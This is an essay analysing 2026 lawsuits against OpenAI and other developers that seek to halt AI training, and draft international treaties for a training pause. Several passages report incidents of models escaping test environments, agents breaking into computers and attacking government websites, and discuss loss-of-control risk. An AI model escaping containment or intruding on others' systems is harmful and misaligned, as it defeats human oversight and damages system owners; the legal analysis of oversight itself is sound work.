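Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, after prosecutors reviewed the ChatGPT logs of the man accused of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts, all under state law, including deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence, defective design and public nuisance (broadly, harm to the health, safety or comfort of a community). Most of the allegations concern the chatbot's effects on users.

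On 28 September, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier asked a judge in Highlands County for a temporary injunction, the state's term for a preliminary injunction. He wants the court to bar OpenAI from developing "any artificial intelligence models without independent third-party guardrails and approval", in the words of WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). He also wants the company to stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida and to stop misrepresenting its safety. The development restriction has no capability threshold, so it would apply to a small transcription model as well as a frontier one.

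*Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Uthmeier's evidence includes the Hugging Face breach, the attack on RubyGems, attempted hacks of US government websites and access to an Australian health portal. Tom's Hardware reports that he also quotes Paul Christiano, OpenAI's new board member, on "a meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. He also quotes Altman, who told the UN Security Council that OpenAI "should not train models" without "an extremely strong case" that people can keep them under control. Uthmeier argues that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast".

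Altman's statement comes closest to a promise because it includes an act and a condition. But "should" expresses a view about what is right, and Altman did not say that a judge would decide whether the case was strong enough. OpenAI has also said that it wants rules for the whole industry, "not just one company", which is not the same as agreeing to a court order that binds only OpenAI.

The June complaint cites some earlier commitments. Florida alleges that OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to a team working on how to control highly capable AI, then gave it only 1% to 2%, mostly on its oldest machines. It also alleges that OpenAI squeezed the safety evaluation of GPT-4o into one week, although its Preparedness Framework required extensive testing. If proved, these allegations could support a deception claim, but neither commitment was a promise to stop training.

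Florida's negligence claim suggests another way to give a commitment legal force. The state alleges that OpenAI voluntarily assumed a duty of care. Florida courts accept that a company can acquire such a duty by taking on a protective task. In *Clay Electric Cooperative v. Johnson* (2003), a truck killed a boy walking to his school bus in the dark, near a streetlight that was out. The company that had agreed to maintain the streetlights owed him a duty of care, although its agreement was with someone else. A developer that undertakes to monitor its agents might similarly owe a duty to the owners of the computers they enter. However, Florida seeks only damages on its negligence claim, and it bases its requests for injunctions on the trade practices statute and public nuisance.

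Uthmeier's larger difficulty is that the complaint predates the July breach and contains no specific request to stop model development. An interim order normally protects the relief a claimant could win at trial. In *De Beers Consolidated Mines v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court overturned a freeze on diamond companies' assets because the freeze concerned matters outside the lawsuit. Florida could point to its general request to "halt the threat of future harm" and could ask to add the later incidents to its complaint. Until it adds them, OpenAI can argue that evidence about a chatbot's conversations does not justify an order about training.

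According to Tom's Hardware, Uthmeier argues that the trade practices statute requires him to show only a "clear legal right", which he can do by persuading the judge that Florida will probably win. If the judge accepts this reading, Florida would not have to prove irreparable harm. Hindustan Times reported that the motion was still pending in mid-November.

### Eight states and self-improving models

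On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They allege public nuisance and violations of consumer protection law, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). They want civil penalties, damages and changes to how ChatGPT treats young users. They also want to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values.

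This halt covers fewer models than Florida's, but its condition may be impossible to meet. No developer can guarantee that a model will behave as intended in every situation, so a strict reading of "ensure" would make the halt permanent. The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* describes the condition as requiring OpenAI to "show" alignment, which the company might do with a safety case. The judges would also have to decide what counts as self-improvement. Many coding models can write software that their developers use to train the next model, and the order would cover all of them if the judges read the term broadly.

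The states rely mainly on evidence about vulnerable users, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged self-harm. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reports that they also cite cybersecurity incidents, and that Arizona argues OpenAI has abandoned its original public-interest mission. Arizona's argument relies partly on an earlier commitment, but the founding mission was too general to require a pause.

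OpenAI replied that it had introduced protections for different age groups and would keep improving them. This addresses the allegations about children but not self-improving models. The states' evidence has the same gap, because proof that a chatbot harmed a teenager does not show what an unreleased research model would do. A judge could accept every allegation about young users and order changes to the product without stopping training.

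### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

On 12 November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit in San Francisco Superior Court. The nonprofits are the Alliance for Secure AI, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. They rely on California's unfair competition law and allege that the companies are creating a public nuisance by endangering health and interfering with property such as computer systems. They want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models "long enough for safety measures to catch up", according to Head Topics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*.

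The suit would bind five companies, which partly addresses the objection that a pause by one company simply helps its rivals, but it does not cover foreign developers. It is also unclear when the pause would end, because the five companies have different safeguards and could "catch up" at different times.

The nonprofits rely heavily on executives' warnings. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that they cite Altman's 2015 remark that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of disastrous outcomes. These statements are of limited use to a judge. Altman spoke before OpenAI had released any model, and Amodei was estimating the risk from AI overall, not from the next training run. Neither said how much a pause would reduce the risk.

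Incidents in which models escaped test environments and attacked government websites are better evidence, because this kind of harm has already begun. The nonprofits could also make more use of the Seoul commitments, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI (now SpaceX's AI unit) all agreed not to develop a model whose risks they cannot keep below their thresholds. That commitment gives a court a clearer standard than an interview does, though the nonprofits would still need evidence that a company had crossed its threshold.

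Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other four companies did not immediately respond. Four days later, California's attorney general brought a separate case against OpenAI, which could continue even if the court decided that the nonprofits had no right to sue.

### Who has the right to sue

Standing, the right to bring a claim, is fairly simple for the attorneys general. Consumer protection statutes let them sue on behalf of the public without having to show that the state itself lost anything.

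The nonprofits have more to prove, because a private claimant must have lost money or property. California voters added this rule in 2004, and it applies to nonprofits as it does to misled customers. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work they had planned to deal with the harms that the companies' models could cause.

In California, an organisation can sometimes sue over a practice because it diverted resources to respond to it. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023), a doctors' association challenged an insurer's policy of penalising doctors who referred patients outside its network. The association said its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to the policy and advising doctors. The Supreme Court of California held that diverting resources is enough if the practice threatened the organisation's mission and the resources were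 used independently of the lawsuit.

The developers can reply that a group that campaigns on AI has only spent its money on what it exists to do. To answer this, each nonprofit needs records showing a particular project it cut back and why. The court will also decide whether one company's models caused the loss or the group was reacting to the whole industry. The Alliance for Secure AI may find these points harder to prove than an organisation that usually works on something else. If at least one of the four has standing, the case can probably proceed.

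Federal courts are stricter about standing. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge by doctors' groups to the rules on an abortion drug. The groups had spent money opposing the rules, but the Court held that an organisation cannot "spend its way into standing". The developers could not use this rule to end the nonprofits' case by moving it to federal court, because a federal judge who found no standing would have to send the case back to state court in San Francisco.

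An application against OpenAI in April 2026 shows how much easier it is to establish standing when the danger is personal. A woman suing as Jane Doe alleged that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to help him stalk her, and she wanted OpenAI to cut off his access (The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access by Mentally Ill* (2026)). She identified a victim, a user and a remedy that would affect one account. The nonprofits describe a danger that everybody shares, which may be far more serious but gives no particular person an obvious right to sue.

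Even if a claimant has standing, California judges can refuse an injunction under the unfair competition law if it would require them to regulate a complex industry. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), an appeals court declined to enforce minimum nursing hours because a state health department was better placed to do so. The nonprofits' best reply is that California has no department that supervises training runs, so the judge would not be displacing one.

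### Training in another state

Florida wants to control work that OpenAI mostly does outside the state. A court with authority over a company can order it to act or not to act in other states, because the order binds the company rather than the land or machines. But the court must have that authority, and Florida law must cover the conduct.

OpenAI sells ChatGPT to millions of Floridians, so a Florida court can very probably hear claims about harm to them. In *Ford Motor Company v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), the Supreme Court let people sue Ford in the states where they had been injured, even though Ford had first sold the cars elsewhere, because it had advertised and sold the same models in those states. This reasoning is harder to extend to an internal research model that no Floridian uses, unless its agents have entered a computer in Florida.

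Tom's Hardware doubts that an order could bind OpenAI outside Florida, because the state's statute makes an injunction "effective throughout the state". Uthmeier might reply that the phrase makes an order valid in every Florida county and does not limit what the company must do to obey it. OpenAI would then cite *BMW of North America v. Gore* (1996). In that case, the Supreme Court overturned a $2 million punitive award to an Alabama buyer whose new car had been repainted, and held that a state may not punish a company in order to change its lawful conduct in other states.

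California has a stronger connection with the developers because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have their headquarters there. But their data centres may be in other states, so they could rely on *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011). Oracle, then based in California, had decided there not to pay certain instructors overtime, and the Supreme Court of California held that the unfair competition law did not cover their unpaid work in other states. The developers would argue that the law likewise does not cover a run in Texas, even if they decided in San Francisco to start it. The nonprofits could answer that engineers in California direct the run minute by minute and can stop it from there. They would also need to show that some of the threatened harm would occur in California.

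#### The Commerce Clause

The US Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states. The Supreme Court has long inferred from this that states may not discriminate against out-of-state business or burden trade far more than the local benefits justify.

Developers would probably rely on *Edgar v. MITE* (1982). An Illinois law let a state official block takeover bids for companies connected with the state, even when most shareholders lived elsewhere. The Supreme Court struck it down because it let one state stop deals across the country for little local benefit. An order from Highlands County that halted OpenAI's training everywhere would raise the same concern.

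The claimants' best answer is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), which upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces. Most of the farms were in other states, and many had to change how they raised pigs to sell in California. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that a state law is invalid merely because it has large effects elsewhere.

*Ross* suggests that Florida should have asked for a different order. It could seek to keep new models off the Florida market unless an independent evaluator had approved how OpenAI trained them. OpenAI would then have a reason to change its training, though it could give up Florida customers instead. An early private claimant similarly asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company showed that it had legitimate safety measures, as he explained in Scientific American's *Why I’m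 Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. But a sales ban, like any rule about release, would not cover models used only internally.

Developers may also argue that nine states could impose nine different rules. Conflict would arise when a company wanted to resume, because an Iowa judge might accept its safeguards while a Kansas judge did not. Orders to stop do not conflict, since a company could obey them all by stopping completely.

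### Is training a model speech?

A developer can argue that it expresses ideas by choosing what a model learns and how it answers, and that stopping training suppresses speech before anyone can hear it. Courts are very suspicious of such prior restraints. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court held that Minnesota violated the freedom of the press by using a public nuisance law to shut down a newspaper that had accused officials of corruption.

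The best reply also comes from a nuisance case. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), New York authorities wanted to close an adult bookshop for a year because people were using it for prostitution. The Supreme Court saw no First Amendment barrier, because the authorities objected to the prostitution and not to the books. If a judge halts a run because its agents are breaking into computers, the order resembles the one in *Arcara*, but if the judge's concern is that the finished model might tell people dangerous things, the developer can invoke *Near*.

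Computer code may be speech, but that does not protect everything a program does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld an order against posting software that broke the copy protection on DVDs. The court accepted that code can communicate ideas, but allowed the restriction because it targeted what the software did.

Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers count as speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in a Florida case about a teenager's suicide declined at that early stage to hold that a Character.AI chatbot's output was protected. The free speech group FIRE asked the court to allow an immediate appeal, and its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argued that assembling words into intelligible messages "is the essence of speech". This argument is strongest against Uthmeier's requests about ChatGPT's manner, such as its use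 of human language to describe itself. A judge could refuse those requests on free speech grounds and still restrict training.

#### xAI's challenges in California and Colorado

xAI has tested some of these arguments in two lawsuits. In *xAI v. Bonta*, it challenged a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The company argued that the law compelled it to speak, took its trade secrets without compensation and was too vague. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win.

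In August, after that ruling, a coalition led by LASST, a legal nonprofit that works on science and technology, filed a brief against xAI's free speech argument. The coalition included the Alliance for Secure AI and the Heat Initiative, which filed their own suit three months later. LASST wrote in its announcement that other industries face transparency rules and "the First Amendment has never stood in the way", which is an overstatement. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that a California law probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech.

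xAI went further in Colorado. In April 2026 it sued to block a law requiring developers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It raised six constitutional claims and argued that developing a model is itself expressive, as JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026) reports. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Colorado's legislature replaced the law in May, before the court had decided whether xAI was right.

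The two cases give only limited support to someone seeking a halt. California's early success shows that a judge will not suspend an AI law merely because a developer invokes free speech. But that law requires companies to publish information, a much smaller burden than stopping work. The Colorado case led to political change but set no precedent, so the question of whether training is expression remains open.

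### Vague conditions and unnamed approvers

Due process requires a law or court order to give people fair notice of what it forbids. Developers have a good argument that "aligned with human values" does not give fair notice, because people disagree about values and researchers disagree about how to test for them. "Long enough for safety measures to catch up" has a similar problem, because a company could not tell from it when it may resume training without risking punishment for contempt of court.

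The claimants can reply that public nuisance has always been a broad idea, and that a judge can make it specific in the order. In *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), the Supreme Court of California upheld an order against members of a street gang in a four-block part of San Jose. It rejected the objection that terms such as "annoying" were too vague, because the rest of the order and the facts of the case made their meaning clear. A developer would also have notice before it faced any penalty, because penalties would apply only to breaches after the court issued the order.

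This reply works only if the judge replaces the claimants' wording. For example, the eight states could ask for an order barring any model from changing its own training code without a named employee's prior approval. Engineers could follow that rule and inspectors could check it.

Another weakness of Florida's request is that it would let an unnamed third-party evaluator approve or reject OpenAI's research, with no standard for the decision. In *Washington ex rel. Seattle Title Trust Company v. Roberge* (1928), Seattle allowed a charity to build a larger home for elderly poor people only if the owners of most of the nearby land agreed. The Supreme Court held that this violated due process, because the neighbours could refuse for selfish or arbitrary reasons and the charity could not appeal. Florida could avoid the problem if the judge appointed the evaluator, set the criteria and reviewed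 any refusal.

### Can federal law displace these suits?

OpenAI first tried to move Florida's case to federal court. It argued that the complaint's reference to the federal children's privacy law raised federal questions, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Florida answered that it had cited the federal law only to show what conduct was unfair under state law. Judge Cannon sent the case back to state court in September.

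Mealey's (2026) reported in *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* that Cannon also found that "complete preemption" did not apply. Under this rare doctrine, federal law takes over a field so fully that even a state claim becomes a federal one. Her ruling decided which court would hear the case, so OpenAI may still argue in Highlands County that a federal law overrides a particular state claim.

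That defence is weak when the claim concerns training, because Congress has passed no law on when a developer may train a model. The President cannot fill that gap alone, since an executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reported in December 2025 that President Trump planned an executive order to bar states from regulating AI. The order he signed that month instead directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and called for legislation.

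The three sets of suits also rely on general laws about nuisance and business conduct, which are harder to challenge than a law written for AI. Congress could still preempt those laws as applied to frontier models. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and the FRONTIER Act, according to its revised summary, would leave more protective state laws in force.

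If the United States reaches an agreement with other countries about AI, developers could make the more unusual argument that it overrides conflicting state law. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court blocked a California law on Holocaust-era insurance policies because it conflicted with the President's agreements with European governments. A general wish to win a technological race is much less definite than those agreements.

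### Does a voluntary pause end the case?

Three days before Florida's motion, OpenAI announced that training of its most capable models was on hold. The company could argue that Florida's request is moot, meaning the court has nothing left to decide.

Courts are sceptical of claims that a case is moot because the defendant has voluntarily stopped the disputed conduct, since the defendant could resume it once the case ends. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government removed a man from its No Fly List while he was suing over it, and said it would not put him back on the list based on what it then knew. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the case could continue because the government had not shown that it would not do the same thing again. State courts have their own rules on mootness, but many follow similar reasoning.

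OpenAI would have trouble meeting that standard because it has said it will resume training when it is confident in its additional safeguards. Its pause is also narrower than the order Florida wants, which covers all models and requires outside approval. If OpenAI announced that it had permanently abandoned a particular model and destroyed its weights, a dispute limited to that model might well be moot.

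A pause can still help the developer, because the claimant will find it harder to explain why the judge must act before trial if no run is under way. A sensible judge might refuse an immediate injunction but require several days' notice before training resumed. If claimants praise a voluntary pause as proof that stopping is feasible, the developer will probably cite the same pause to argue that no order is necessary.

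### Company A's defences

Suppose Company A has its headquarters in California and the state's attorney general sues to stop its training run. Company A could not seriously dispute the attorney general's right to sue. An objection that the chips are in Texas would be weak if the company's staff run the training from California and signed the commitment there.

Company A's earlier promise would weaken the vagueness defence most. The company wrote the threshold and named the two safeguards, so it cannot easily claim not to understand them. The promise also helps against the free speech defence, because the order would depend on the model's ability to break into computers, not on the content of its output.

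Company A's most useful response may be to pause the training run on the morning of the hearing. The judge could still continue with the case if the company refused to say when it would resume. But if it signed an enforceable undertaking to keep the run stopped until both safeguards were in place, the attorney general would already have most of what they sued for.

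## International law: what states have promised and what a pause treaty would add

An American court can stop a company within its jurisdiction from training a model, but a developer in Beijing could continue. To halt frontier training everywhere, states would have to promise one another to stop it and then make the companies on their own territory comply, which is much more than they have promised so far.

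### Declarations and dialogues

A treaty binds the states that join it. Soft law, which includes most declarations from international summits, sets expectations but creates no legal duty. A state that ignores it may still lose trust or influence.

The main international statements on frontier AI are soft law. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to work together to identify the risks and develop policies to address them. In the Seoul Declaration of May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU called for more cooperation on AI safety. The next day, a larger group of ministers said they wanted to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. None of these texts specifies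 what a government will do when a model crosses such a threshold. The clause on not developing a model is in the companies' separate Seoul commitments.

The declarations could still help in an argument about a binding rule, because a government that has acknowledged catastrophic risk in writing will find it awkward to deny that risk before a tribunal.

After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). An agreement to talk does not oblige either country to stop a training run. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends using the talks to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare ways to check compliance. Negotiators would need both before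 drafting a serious treaty.

### The Framework Convention on AI

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has produced a treaty on AI, known as the Framework Convention, to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature in September 2024. Article 16 mentions a moratorium or ban, so it sounds like a possible basis for a pause.

The duty is quite weak. Each party must assess whether it needs a moratorium, a ban or another measure for certain uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government could comply fully by making the assessment and deciding that it needs no ban. The clause also refers to uses of AI, and Article 3 excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.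 A training run in which agents broke into a hospital's records might fall within that exception, but an ordinary training run would not.

The Convention is not yet in force. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). The Convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states (Portfolio, *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb*, 2026). The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state. Even if four more signatories had ratified in December, a three-month waiting period would have delayed entry into force until April 2027.

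Once the Convention is in force, parties can choose how to deal with private companies. The Dutch Treaty Database records that Norway will apply the Convention's obligations to them directly, while Ukraine will use other measures. The EU will rely on its AI Act, and its declaration covers companies that sell AI systems, make them available or use them. The declaration doesn't mention companies that are only developing a system, so it adds little to the dispute over whether EU law applies to unreleased models.

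The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the Convention "expressive hard law", according to Portfolio. It has the form of a binding treaty, but for now it mainly lets governments signal support for regulating AI.

### Duties before ratification

Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The United States never joined the Vienna Convention, but it accepts many of its rules as customary law. A signatory can end the duty by making clear that it will not join the treaty, as the United States did in 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court.

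A signatory's duty not to defeat a treaty's purpose before ratifying it would matter more under a treaty that limited the size of training runs than under a broad human rights convention. Allowing one risky training run would hardly defeat the purpose of such a convention. But if a state signed a treaty limiting training runs and then rushed through an enormous run before ratifying it, the other signatories could fairly argue that it had defeated the treaty's purpose.

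### When a state's own declaration binds it

A state can also bind itself without a treaty. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states, to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. The Court told France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on the two countries while the case was pending. France refused to take part in the case and continued testing. In 1974 its president and ministers said publicly that the tests planned for that summer would be its last in the atmosphere.

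In *Nuclear Tests* (1974), the Court held by nine votes to six that these statements bound France, and that it therefore had nothing left to decide. A state's public declaration is binding if the state intends it to be, even if nobody accepts the promise or gives anything in return. Under American contract law, courts usually won't enforce a public promise made for nothing in return.

The Court reads such promises narrowly. When France announced underground tests in 1995, New Zealand tried to reopen the case, but the Court refused because the 1974 judgment concerned atmospheric tests. A government that promised not to let companies "deploy" a dangerous model would similarly remain free to let them train it. In a 1986 border dispute, the Court declined to hold Mali to a remark its president made in an interview, noting that Mali and its neighbour could have made an ordinary agreement if they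 had wanted to be bound. The governments that endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul declarations could also have negotiated a treaty, and the declarations' general wording makes an intention to be bound even harder to find.

Under the rule in *Nuclear Tests*, a president who announced that his country would allow no training run above a stated size until 2028 might well create a binding duty. The rule covers only states and the officials who speak for them, so the remarks that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made about training at the UN Security Council do not bind the company under it.

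It may also be impossible to take such a promise to court. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China accepts it in general.

### Whether precaution removes the need for imminence

Under the precautionary principle, lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off measures against serious harm. Governments endorsed a version of it in the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development. Supporters of a pause can invoke it in response to demands for proof of imminent harm. International courts have considered precaution in several environmental disputes, and have generally been willing to act on uncertain evidence but have still required urgency.

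#### Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros: a danger that was too uncertain

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia signed a treaty to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989 because it feared damage to wetlands and to Budapest's drinking water. It later argued before the International Court of Justice that necessity excused this. For that defence to succeed, breaking the obligation must be the state's only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril.

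The Court accepted that the environment can be an essential interest. It added that a peril can count as imminent, "however far off it might be", if it is certain and inevitable. Hungary had shown only that the dangers were possible, and it could have protected the water in other ways. In 1997 the Court held that Hungary had no right to abandon the work and that Czechoslovakia had no right to divert the river on its own. It told Hungary and Slovakia, which had taken over Czechoslovakia's part in the project, to negotiate.

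This ruling mostly weakens the legal case for a pause. A catastrophe ten years away could satisfy the test if it were certain, but hardly any AI researcher claims certainty. A state that broke a trade agreement to cut off a rival's supply of chips would struggle to plead necessity. The ruling would be more helpful once a pause treaty existed, because a government could not justify abandoning the treaty by citing a vague fear of falling behind.

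#### Pulp Mills: no shift in the burden of proof

Argentina sued Uruguay in 2006 over two pulp mills on the river that forms their border, and asked the ICJ to suspend construction until it had decided the case. The Court required an urgent risk of irreparable harm to Argentina's rights before it would grant such an interim order. It refused by 14 votes to one because building the mills did not itself threaten imminent damage, but it added that Uruguay was building at its own risk.

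When the Court gave its final judgment in 2010, one mill had been running for more than two years. The Court declared that Uruguay had broken its procedural duty to notify a joint river commission before authorising the mills, but found that Argentina had not proved that the mill polluted the river unlawfully, and the mill stayed open. The Court said that a precautionary approach might help it interpret the river treaty but did not reverse the burden of proof.

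The judgment recognised a general duty to assess the environmental impact of an industrial project that may cause significant harm across a border. A state could argue that this duty extends to a training run whose agents might attack foreign computers. No international court has extended it that way, and the duty would probably require an assessment rather than a halt.

#### MOX Plant: an assurance instead of an order

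Ireland made a similar request in 2001, when the United Kingdom was about to open a nuclear fuel plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea. Ireland asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to suspend the plant's authorisation until an arbitration panel could take over the case. The Tribunal could act only if protecting Ireland's rights or preventing serious harm to the sea was too urgent to wait for the panel.

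The United Kingdom assured the Tribunal that the plant would cause no additional shipments of radioactive material before the following summer. The Tribunal relied on this and let the plant open. It still ordered the two governments to exchange information, monitor the risks and work out measures to prevent pollution, because prudence and caution required them to cooperate. A state defending a training run might get the same result by promising that the model's agents would have no internet access until the hearing.

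#### Southern Bluefin Tuna: a limit the states had already agreed

The claimants did better in a dispute over southern bluefin tuna. Australia, New Zealand and Japan had agreed catch limits, but Japan then exceeded them under what it called an experimental programme to gather data about the stock. In 1999 Australia and New Zealand asked the same Tribunal to stop the programme.

The scientists disagreed about whether the stock was recovering, and the Tribunal said it could not conclusively assess their evidence. It still found the situation urgent, partly because everyone agreed that the stock was at its lowest level in history. It ordered all three countries to keep to the last agreed catch limits, and told Japan to count any experimental catch against its quota unless the others consented. A year later an arbitration panel decided that it had no jurisdiction and lifted the order.

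This is the best international precedent for a pause based on an earlier commitment. The judges could act as a precaution while the science was unsettled, and they did not have to work out how much fishing was safe because the three governments had already agreed on a number. States have not agreed on an equivalent number for AI training, so a tribunal asked to stop a run today would have to invent one.

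### Why a treaty usually cannot stop a company

A treaty binds states, so a developer usually doesn't have to follow it until domestic law requires it to. The leading American case is *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). A treaty required American authorities to tell José Medellín and 50 other Mexicans that they had a right to contact their consulate, and the authorities failed to do so. In 2004 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had to review their convictions and sentences. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply, and Texas refused.

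The Supreme Court sided with Texas. It agreed that the United States had a duty under international law, but held that American courts could not enforce the ICJ's judgment directly. A treaty becomes enforceable domestic law only if its terms show that it should apply directly or if Congress passes a statute to carry it out. The President could not make the judgment enforceable on his own. Texas executed Medellín that August.

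In the United States, a pause treaty would therefore need the consent of two thirds of the senators voting. With all 100 voting, Democrats would need 11 Republicans to join their 56 members in the next Senate. Congress would then have to give an agency the power to stop a run and punish a company that continued, as the pending FRONTIER Act would do for emergencies. Congress has passed laws to carry out demanding treaties before. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites the law that applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to American companies and the amendments to the Clean Air Act that followed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

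Courts in some countries apply treaties more readily. Dutch courts, for example, can apply a treaty provision directly if it is clear enough to bind private parties. That could matter because a Dutch company is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines.

### Two draft treaties that replace proof of harm

No government has adopted a treaty that requires a pause in training, but researchers have drafted several. Such a treaty has to specify what should stop a run when nobody can prove that harm is coming. One draft would stop a run over a failed audit, and another would stop it based on the amount of computing it uses.

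#### A conditional treaty based on audits

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty that would let a large run continue only while it passed inspection. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set a threshold based mainly on the number of computing operations used in training. Above it, the procedure would be as follows:

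1. Public testers with deep access to the model evaluate it at intervals during development, and accredited private auditors check the company's security and risk management.
2. The developer may have to present a safety case showing that the risks are below stated levels.
3. The institutes decide whether the model poses an unacceptable risk, whether from misuse, malfunction or loss of control.
4. If it does, the state concerned must make sure that development pauses.

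The run can therefore stop because of what the model can do, before it has hurt anyone. Under the draft, the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, and a pause follows if they determine that it does. But the draft does not specify what happens when an institute is unconvinced that a model is safe and also unable to establish that it is dangerous. A real treaty would have to, because that is likely to be the usual situation.

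Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that current tests are weak. A model that cannot answer questions about making a biological weapon is probably safe in that respect, but one that can answer them may still be unable to help a novice build anything. They describe researcher Luca Righetti's suggestion that institutes use tests strong enough to persuade a sceptical public, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a weapon with a model's help. Such a trial would provide good evidence but might take longer than the training run.

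An institute may be able to examine in depth only the models developed in its own country, so institutes would have to recognise one another's results. China, for example, would have to trust an American institute's findings about American models.

#### A fixed limit on computing

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California organisation that considers superintelligent AI an extinction risk. Their draft would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations and limit further training of models that existed when the agreement took effect to 10^23. Runs above 10^22 would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission.

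These limits are very low. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and California's safety law starts at 10^26. They set the limits low because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

Under the draft's definitions, if a developer exceeds the limits without permission, the parties to the treaty must assume that it is trying to create superintelligence. They do not have to prove that the model is dangerous, and the developer cannot defend itself by arguing that the model would have been harmless. A technical body could allow exceptions for work such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

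That body could also pause an approved run if monitoring revealed worrying abilities or behaviour, and keep it paused until it considered the run safe. The United States and China would sit on an executive council above it, and either could veto its decisions. Under the draft, a run above 10^22 operations could start only with both countries' consent, but either country could apparently block an order to pause it. A government might be tempted to veto an order concerning its own leading company. Negotiators could fix this by letting a pause order stand unless both countries voted to lift it.

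#### What follows a breach

In the MIRI draft, a state that discovers a prohibited run must report and stop it, and the run may resume only with the technical body's approval. If a government refuses to act, the other states would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could then disrupt the project in other ways. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, Aaron Scher also discusses destroying a violator's infrastructure.

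Bombing a data centre would raise a much harder legal question than imposing sanctions. The UN Charter prohibits force between states except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, and a treaty between the United States and China could not remove that protection from a third country. The Security Council can act against any "threat to the peace", so it would not have to find that an attack was imminent. But each of its five permanent members has a veto, including the United States and China, the two countries with the leading developers.

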